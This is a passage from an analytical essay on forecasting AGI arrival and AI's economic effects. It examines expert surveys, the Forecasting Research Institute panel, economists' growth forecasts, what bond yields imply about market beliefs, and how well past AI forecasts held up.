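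Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about surgeons may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

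Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given years or probabilities. For tasks, forecasts reached 50% after 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and after 34 when they were given years. The effect also appears on narrower questions. People asked about 2043 gave a median chance of 50% that AI could fully replace a retail salesperson by then, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance gave an earlier year.

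It isn't clear which format to trust, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. One plausible explanation for the difference, though nobody has shown it to be the reason, is that someone asked when there will be a 10% chance has to name a date, while someone asked for the probability within ten years can answer zero. The first format may push people into stating a chance of early arrival that they hadn't thought about, and the second may let them overlook one.

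Many differences that sound substantive are small by comparison:

| What changes | Shift in the median date |
|---|---|
| Occupations instead of tasks, 2023 | 69 years later |
| Starting from years instead of probabilities, tasks | 17 years later |
| A survey in 2023 instead of 2022, tasks | 13 years earlier |
| Undergraduate education in Asia instead of elsewhere, tasks | 11 years earlier |
| Superforecasters instead of experts, 2026 panel | 3 years earlier |

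The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 probably reflects some real change in opinion, since the wording stayed the same. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. But on 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the median date moved by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about the distant goal than about the steps towards it. The central estimate and the early tail can also move in opposite directions. For occupations, the 50% date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but the 10% date was later.

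Respondents don't seem aware of how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 44% said "Not much" and only 10% said "A lot." Yet one respondent in seven put the probability of it arriving within 40 years at 10% or less, and one in seven put it at 95% or more.

Later writers usually leave out the second milestone. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the tasks result. A reader of those six would think that researchers expect machines to surpass people in the 2040s, without learning that answers to an almost identical question put the date in the next century.

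### Answers from December 2024

The newest round was published in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the 50% date had moved to 2042 for tasks and to 2098 for occupations. The gap between the two dates had shrunk to 56 years, but the survey team still couldn't explain it. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024.

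Introducing their own survey, Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever one asks. The forecasts in this series haven't followed that pattern, since the predicted time remaining has shrunk by more than the time that passed between surveys.

The survey answers are already old for a forecast about AI. In the fourteen months after researchers gave them, the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 12 hours. The survey's forecast moved five years earlier between the last two rounds, and if that trend continued, researchers would now say 2032. That could be a reasonable guess about the next survey, but it is much weaker as evidence about AI, because anyone who thinks the evidence already supports 2032 can say so without waiting for another survey.

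In the small, more recent Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists. Playtech reports that another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which brings the total to two thirds of the sample. But the poll defined AGI as performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much weaker standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. Respondents also gave one answer rather than a distribution. Over half said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some who think it is close must expect that breakthrough soon.

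### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids some of the problems of comparing one survey with the next. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. It has sent out surveys about once a month since June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations averaging 92 words.

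Because panellists give three percentiles for most quantities, the institute can separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement among forecasters. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, but saw a one in four chance that the share would be below 9% (the 25th percentile).

Even a carefully written question can anchor forecasts. The survey gave the panel a current level of 2% of working hours, taken from an early version of a study. A later version put the level at 4.1%, which reduced the rise implied by the median forecast from ninefold to a little over fourfold. The experts might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the later figure, but there is no way to tell how much higher.

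Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them, across all the questions that let people express uncertainty. They measure total variation as the variance of a pool of everyone's distributions, which splits into these two parts as described earlier. If the pool has a standard deviation of 10 points and the two parts are equal, each alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7. Someone who read only one typical expert's forecast would therefore see about 70% of the full spread, as would someone who collected everyone's central estimates but ignored their ranges.

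The even split is an average over many questions about adoption, science and investment, and may not hold for AGI. The 2023 survey suggests that part of the disagreement comes from people reading a question differently. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than say that experts disagree. Clearer questions might reduce the variation that comes from different readings, but more information about AI wouldn't.

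### The panel's AGI dates

In April and May 2026 the panel made the forecast described earlier, an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement is 2050 if it happens before 2100, and around 2057 without that condition. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance of agreement by 2047.

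The published figures show only that the chance of AGI by 2030 is at most about 20%. A lognormal curve through the experts' 25% and 50% dates gives 2.4% by 2030 if AGI arrives this century, or about 2% overall. This estimate may be close to what the median panellist believes, but it is probably lower than the panel's average probability, for the same reason that 2% became 12.3% in the older survey. Nobody can say how much lower without the individual answers.

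Experts in the same survey gave dramatic change a higher probability when asked a different question. The institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is a "technology of the century" at level 8, agriculture is a "technology of the millennium" at level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. Experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with roughly a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

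The two figures can be reconciled, because AI might transform society before it outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation. The institute also reports medians for the AGI dates but averages for the scale, so that the percentages add up to 100%, and an average gives more weight to people who expect the largest effects. Either way, 2050 and 2057 are not the panel's estimates of when AI will become important.

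The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons are hard to reconcile with each other. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which would mean a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would need another 1.2 doublings to reach eight hours and would get there around September 2027. Yet the median expert gave only a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030.

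These answers imply that progress will soon slow to less than a quarter of its current speed. Experts may expect that, and one reason would be an end to the growth in spending. I suspect many of them answered the near-term question from the chart and the long-term one from a general feeling that eight-hour tasks are hard. The two medians may also come from different respondents. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which are more consistent with each other. The public's date for eight hours was 2037.

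### Who answers

The average answer from a large sample can be precise without being representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to the 2023 survey, of whom about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined. He thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. Although his objection was to the questions on risk, the survey also lacks his timeline forecast because he didn't take part.

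If the people who didn't answer would have given full automation within 20 years an average chance of 6%, rather than the respondents' 12.3%, the average for everyone invited would be about 7%. Surveying more respondents of the same kind would not reveal this difference. The 2024 round had a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 respondents remaining after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead, argues that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is, and attributes them partly to the short description published with the 2022 results.

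The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that people optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to become AI researchers, which would make the forecast dates too early. Portfolio reports the opposite concern, that the leading companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from, so their staff are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies.

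Murphy and colleagues' panel doesn't show such a divide. The differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists were small, and few were statistically significant. But the industry group also includes people outside the companies building the most advanced models, and 25 interviews are too few to measure a difference. Both findings could be right if the division is between a few leading companies and everyone else.

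Müller and Bostrom could see the effect of selection directly because they surveyed four groups. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while the 100 most-cited authors and members of the Greek AI association both gave a median of 2050. The conference group had a response rate of 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association, and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The overall median was 2040. The published median of 2075 for a 90% chance excludes the 28 people who said the chance would never reach that level.

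Agreement between different groups is less reassuring because none of them has a record on this kind of question. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and warn against treating the results as a reliable guide to the truth. Superforecasters earned their record on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly. When the panel's experts and superforecasters both give 80% to AGI this century, they may be drawing on the same public arguments. The institute can score its panel on questions that resolve within a few years. The forecasters who do best would deserve more trust on similar questions, but only slightly more on the date of AGI, since someone can predict a trend's next year well and still be wrong about where it stops.

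## Economists' growth forecasts and bond prices

The date AGI arrives does not determine how fast the economy would grow afterwards. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how capable AI will be at the end of 2030 and how fast the American economy would grow at each level of capability. On average, the economists gave rapid AI progress a 14.0% chance, but their median forecast was for growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years.

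These answers are consistent because the economists expect even rapid AI to raise growth only to about 3.5%. If they are wrong about that, the same median forecast could be compatible with a much higher probability of fast growth.

### Who answered, and what they forecast

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, plus 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists study growth and technology, and 24 study AI. Only two of the economists came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel prize winners.

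The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers to match the invitation list. This lowered the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. Senior North American economists seem to expect less growth from AI, but the sample was small and one respondent's answers could count up to 13 times as much as another's.

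The Forecasting Research Institute had already used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios with its expert panel. They describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, whether or not companies have adopted it. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be a future panel's most common choice. This avoids the earlier confusion between probabilities and vote shares, but the 14.0% is still a forecast of a panel's judgment. Respondents also read in the question that the earlier panel expected 22.3% of votes to go to "rapid", and some may have started from that number.

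| Scenario | Economists' average probability | Median growth, 2025–2029 | Median growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| All things considered | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

An overall growth forecast of 2.5% is high compared with official and private forecasts. Eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 lie between 1.9% and 2.1%.

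The 3.3% forecast is for growth in the years before AI surpasses people, because the first growth period ends in 2029 and the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The late 2040s are a better test of growth afterwards, and the median for that period rises only to 3.5%. At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years instead of 28, and in 2050 it is about 25% larger than in the all-things-considered forecast.

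AI experts (the industry and policy groups combined) gave rapid progress a 16.1% chance and expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s if it happened. A quarter of them gave a median growth forecast of 10% or more. Every group's median was far below the 30% growth that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

The law of total expectation says that mean growth overall is the average of mean growth in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities:

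overall mean = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + *p*₃*m*₃.

If we treat the economists' medians for 2025–2029 as means, this gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%,

which matches their overall forecast. For the late 2040s it gives 2.6%, against a stated 2.5%.

The test is weaker than it looks because this law need not hold for medians, as the earlier 85/15 mixture of ordinary and explosive growth showed. The median forecasts can also come from different economists, so they could match even if no single economist's forecasts did.

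Suppose the economists had forecast 15% growth under rapid AI. The overall mean would then be 4.1%. The overall median would be about 2.6%, estimated using the standard deviation of about 1.4 points that Karger and colleagues calculate for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. A reader who sees only a median forecast of 2.5% therefore can't tell whether the forecaster thinks rapid AI would make growth slightly faster or six times as fast, and needs the conditional forecast to find out.

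For the same reason, the probability that economists give to rapid AI progress can change without changing their median growth forecast. Economists on the institute's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main sample, but both groups had a median growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029.

Karger and colleagues also checked each expert's answers against the weighted average, but very loosely. They flagged a forecast only if it differed from the average by more than five times its own value, so someone who expected 2.5% could have conditional forecasts averaging 15%. They were stricter about a rule that does hold for medians, which is that the overall median must lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians. They invited experts to revise flagged answers and dropped any that still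 broke this rule. The process lowered the economists' median for 2025–2029 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

### The chance of growth above 10%

Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for growth, both overall and under rapid progress. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the median of the 10th percentiles and the median of the 90th percentiles. To show disagreement, they also fitted a normal distribution to each person's answers and combined the distributions in a linear pool.

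For growth in 2025–2029, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval of 1.0% to 4.0% overall, and their pooled distribution gives 0.73% to 4.56%. Under rapid AI progress, the intervals are 1.2% to 5.5% for the medians and 1.21% to 6.42% for the pool. The pooled intervals are wider mainly because their upper ends are higher. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median 90th percentile is 7.0%, and the pool's is 8.43%.

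The pools give these probabilities to growth above 10%:

| Group | 2025–2029 overall | 2025–2029 if rapid | 2045–2049 overall | 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Most of these numbers don't fit together. The overall chance of growth above 10% should be at least the chance of rapid progress multiplied by the chance of such growth if progress is rapid. For economists in 2025–2029, that is 14.0% × 1.5%, or 0.2%, but the pool gives 0.0%. Of the eight pairs in the table, only the economists' forecast for the late 2040s passes. (The check is approximate, since people who expect very fast growth from rapid AI may also think rapid AI less likely.)

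The normal curves probably explain much of this. Suppose an economist's median is 2.5% and their 90th percentile is 4.0%. A normal curve through those points puts the chance of growth above 10% at less than one in a billion, but the two answers are consistent with a chance of up to 10%. So even if an economist believed there was a small chance of explosive growth and answered honestly, the fitted curve could have left it out.

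Karger and colleagues also cap the pooled distributions at 10% growth, so that a few extreme forecasts don't dominate the variance. Some respondents gave much higher numbers, but the cap treats growth of 11% and 40% alike, which affects the mean. In the economists' pooled distribution for the late 2040s, there is a 5.0% chance of growth above 10% if progress is rapid. Those cases contribute 0.5 percentage points to mean growth under rapid progress if growth in them is exactly 10%, and 1.5 points if it is 30%.

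A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile for growth in that period at 10% or higher, so they see at least a one in ten chance of double-digit growth if AI progress is rapid. The survey doesn't establish how far above 10% they think growth could go.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the pooled forecast into four parts. They use each person's overall and rapid-progress distributions to infer that person's forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, then apply the law of total variance once across scenarios and once across forecasters. The shares for economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029 are as follows.

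| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy therefore produces roughly fifty times as much variance as disagreement about AI. The shares are almost the same for the late 2040s.

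Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes all the variance between scenarios, about 5%, to disagreement about AI capabilities. But nearly all of that 5% is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast, so the summary greatly overstates the disagreement Karger and colleagues found.

The 0.3% is small partly because of how the method works. The contribution from disagreement about AI is

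(difference in mean growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities given to "rapid".

The published shares imply that rapid progress adds only about 1 point to mean growth, and that the economists' probabilities for it have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The formula then gives this disagreement a contribution of 1² × 0.08², or 0.0064, to the total variance of 2.23. If the economists thought rapid progress would add 10 points to growth, the same disagreement would contribute a hundred times as much.

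An example in the paper's appendix shows the reversal. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Disagreement about AI then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for about 3%. So Cunningham could be right about people who expect large effects, even though Karger and colleagues are right about this sample.

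Karger and colleagues' method also discards some relevant forecasts. Suppose someone forecasts 3% growth overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but gives a 20% chance to a scenario with mean growth of 10%. The gap between scenarios alone would require a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the method implies a negative variance for the remaining scenarios. They removed such cases, which were 7% of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 and 16% for the late 2040s. Some of those respondents may have been inconsistent, but others may have believed in a small second peak at very fast growth, which a normal distribution can't represent.

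Karger and colleagues also point out that two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may have different AI in mind, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it. The method mistakenly counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that people who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

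### Why the expected effects differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have very small effects on growth. Karger and colleagues report his 2024 estimate that realistic near-term adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). He starts by multiplying the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by how much AI reduces them. For example, if AI cut costs by 14% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7%, or 0.07 points a year over a decade. Acemoglu thinks most tasks exposed to current AI are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

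Other estimates that use similar reasoning are higher. Karger and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel, who get gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and Filippucci and others, who get 0.25 to 0.6. All of these estimates concern AI that does some tasks more cheaply and don't cover AI that can do nearly everything a worker can.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider that second case. According to Karger and colleagues, they give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They argue that the number of workers limits growth today. A company can buy more machines, but without more people to run them, each new machine adds less output than the one before. If machines can do the work themselves, the economy can use its output to build more machines, which produce more output.

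If a constant share *s* of output goes into new machines, each unit of capital produces *a* units of output a year, and a share *d* of the capital wears out, then growth in an economy without workers is

*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*.

With *s* at 25% and *d* at 5%, growth is 3.3% if *a* is one third, and 15% if *a* is 0.8. For explosive growth, the machines that replace labour must therefore also be cheap compared with what they produce. If AI also automates research, *a* keeps rising and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek's review, which Karger and colleagues cite for the most optimistic view, describes models in which automating both production and research makes growth faster than exponential.

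The main reply is that if the economy needs many kinds of work in fixed proportions, the work AI can't do is a bottleneck that limits total output, however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose AI takes over 80% of all labour at no cost, and everyone moves to the remaining 20%. Five times as many people then do that work, so output can rise at most fivefold. A fivefold rise spread over 20 years adds 8 percentage points a year to growth, after which the boost ends.

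This reply allows for faster growth than the economists forecast. In the same example, an extra percentage point of growth for 20 years requires AI to take over only 18% of labour. The rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists must therefore expect much of that ability to go unused for a long time, or expect shortages of something other than labour, such as energy, land or materials.

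In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned limited supplies of electricity and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and the possibility that rapid AI progress would cause unrest or worse.

Slow adoption is a good explanation for modest growth before 2030, but a much weaker one for the late 2040s, when companies would have had at least 15 years to use AI that outperforms their staff. If the fivefold gain in the example took 40 years to spread, it would still add 4 percentage points to annual growth. An advocate of explosive growth can also argue that past technologies spread slowly because people had to reorganise companies around them, and that sufficiently capable AI could do some of that reorganising itself. But laws, contracts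 and customers' preferences could still hold back adoption, and nobody has observed an economy with such AI.

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have anchored too closely on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. If so, that is a reason to raise the forecasts for rapid progress, but it doesn't show by how much.

About 23% of the economists, after weighting, expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–2029 if AI progress was rapid. In that scenario, they expected 46.6% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, while the other economists expected 58.0%. The first group seems to imagine AI replacing workers, while most of the others imagine it helping workers. Averaging the two groups' forecasts therefore gives a growth rate that fits neither view.

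### What a long-term bond can reveal

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save today, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates.

Consider a bond that pays one unit of goods in *T* years, with no risk of default or inflation. An investor who buys it for *P* gives up *P* units of consumption now. For the last unit bought, the loss equals the expected gain:

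*P* × *u*′(*c*₀) = exp(−ρ*T*) × E[*u*′(*c*_T)].

Here *u*′(*c*) is marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption to someone who already consumes *c*, E is the expected value, and ρ measures impatience. The bond's yearly real interest rate is *r* = −ln(*P*)/*T*, so

*r* = ρ − (1/*T*) ln E[*u*′(*c*_T)/*u*′(*c*₀)].

With log utility, marginal utility is 1/*c*, and an extra unit is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the formula becomes

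*r* = ρ − (1/*T*) ln E[exp(−*gT*)].

When growth is certain, the second part is simply *g*. For the 85/15 mixture of 2.5% and 15% growth, over 20 years it is

−(1/20) × ln(0.85 × exp(−0.5) + 0.15 × exp(−3)) = 3.2%.

Mean growth in the mixture is 4.4%, which is higher than the long bond implies. The bond pays the same amount in either scenario, but in the fast scenario people have become 20 times richer, so the payment is worth very little to them. That scenario accounts for 68% of mean output after 20 years but only 1.4% of the bond's price.

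The gap grows with the length of the bond:

| Horizon | Mean growth | Growth part of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 20 years | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| 50 years | 4.4% | 2.8% |

A long bond's price also contains almost no information about how fast growth would be in the fast scenario. If that growth were infinite instead of 15%, the 20-year figure would rise only from 3.2% to 3.3%. A probability *p* of enormous wealth adds at most −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the interest rate over *T* years. Over 20 years, this maximum is 0.8 percentage points for a probability of 15% and 3.5 points for a probability of 50%.

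A chance of human extinction also raises interest rates. Someone who may not be alive to spend the money values the bond less, and a probability *p* of extinction before the bond pays adds exactly −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the interest rate. A high rate therefore couldn't show whether investors expected AI to make them richer or to cause extinction, but a low rate would be evidence that they expected neither.

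Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (also one of Karger's co-authors) and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They support it with evidence that higher long-term real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, and conclude that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

Bond yields are better evidence against a high probability of explosive growth than against a moderate one. Long-term inflation-protected American government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. With log utility, ordinary growth of 1.5% in consumption per person and an impatience rate of 1%, the formula gives 2.5% without any chance of explosive growth. It also gives 2.5% with an impatience rate of about 0.25% and a 15% chance of 15% growth. Nobody can measure impatience well enough to tell which case is right. If the chance of 15% growth were 50%,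 investors would have to prefer future consumption to present consumption by about 2% a year to produce the same yield, which is hard to believe.

The result also depends on assuming log utility. If marginal utility instead falls with the square of consumption, ordinary growth of 1.5% contributes 3.0 points to the interest rate, which is more than the whole observed yield. The chance of a boom still adds at most 0.8 points. An error in the assumed shape of utility can therefore change the predicted rate by more than the chance of a boom does.

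Bond prices also can't show whether the economists in the survey are right about AI's effects. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds only 1 point to growth for 20 years, it raises the 20-year interest rate by about 0.13 points. Rates would be low if investors thought rapid AI progress was unlikely, and also if they thought it was likely but unimportant for growth.

#### Risk, inequality and who trades

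People buy safe bonds partly as insurance against hard times, and this lowers the interest rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that consumption in 20 years will be half of what it would otherwise be. Because the bond would be worth more to its owner in that case, the rate falls by about a quarter of a percentage point. This cancels the effect of a 5% chance of enormous wealth. If AI increases the chance of both, the interest rate might not move.

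Inequality can reverse the effect, because the formula depends on the consumption of the people who buy bonds, not on the economy's output. Suppose that in the fast scenario AI's owners receive all the gains, while the typical bond buyer loses a job or a business and consumes half as much as today. A 15% chance of that scenario lowers the growth part of the 20-year rate from 2.5% to about 1.0%. Investors who fear losing out from explosive growth save more, which lowers the interest rate.

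The surveyed economists expect some movement in this direction. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast is that the richest tenth of households will own 80% of wealth by 2050, compared with 75% in their overall forecast, and that workers' share of output will fall to 45% instead of 50%. But they also expect the median household's income to be higher with rapid progress, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. The view that typical savers will become poorer is therefore a minority one, though not negligible. In the economists' pooled forecast, there is about a one in seven chance that less than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050 if progress is rapid.

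The bond market could also give too little weight to a well-informed minority. Central banks, pension funds and insurers hold many long-term bonds for reasons that have little to do with growth forecasts. A few investors who expect explosive growth can bet against those bonds, but only with as much money as others will lend them. They profit early only if other investors adopt their view. If they profit when the boom arrives, they may already be so rich that the extra money hardly matters to them. They can also act on the same belief more directly by buying shares in AI companies.

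Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoid some of these problems in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying changes in interest rates instead of their level. Comparing the days before and after an event cancels out any constant error in the assumed impatience rate. They found that long-term American bond yields fell, on average, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model with one representative investor, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or saw less chance of extreme outcomes, whether great wealth or extinction.

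By the formula above, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in a 20-year rate would correspond to the chance of enormous wealth dropping from 15% to about 13%. But yields respond to surprises, and a very capable new model can still disappoint investors who expected more. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

The assumption of a representative investor is the most doubtful, because it removes inequality from the model. If bond buyers expect to lose from AI, a release that makes rapid progress look more likely would also push long-term yields down. Bond yields alone can't separate the two explanations, because they don't show whose consumption investors expect to rise.

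## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Investors and economists may wait decades to learn whether they were right about AI and growth, but many shorter forecasts have already come due. The median of a wide forecast is almost never exactly right, so a fairer test is whether 80% intervals contained the outcome about 80% of the time, and whether the misses fell on the fast side about as often as on the slow side.

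Both checks need many questions. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals has a 15% chance of missing at least three of seven independent questions. If they miss three, all three misses will fall on the same side a quarter of the time.

### A one-year survey with stated intervals

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 answered. About a third also gave 80% intervals. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected fast progress, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened.

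| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
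| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The accuracy of the median was a poor guide to the quality of the intervals. The FrontierMath median was almost exact, but nearly a quarter of the intervals missed the outcome. For SWE-bench, 87% of the intervals contained the outcome even though the median was seven points too high.

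Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If each outcome were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least five would be above it 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the group was too cautious. The 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence than 906 intervals about separate outcomes would.

The FrontierMath forecast was also partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% too high, so the combined forecast was almost right.

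The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents did no better on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, and the average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

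People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, a forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off, if they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards it. Accuracy on the 2025 forecasts is therefore little help in choosing between the two groups' timelines.

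### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results.

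| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these percentages are the chances of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50% over many questions. Four independent, calibrated forecasts would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25.

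But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the superforecasters gave it roughly a one in ten chance and the experts roughly one in four. A calibrated forecaster should expect surprises of that size regularly. The truth is probably somewhere between these two readings, and the experts did better on either one.

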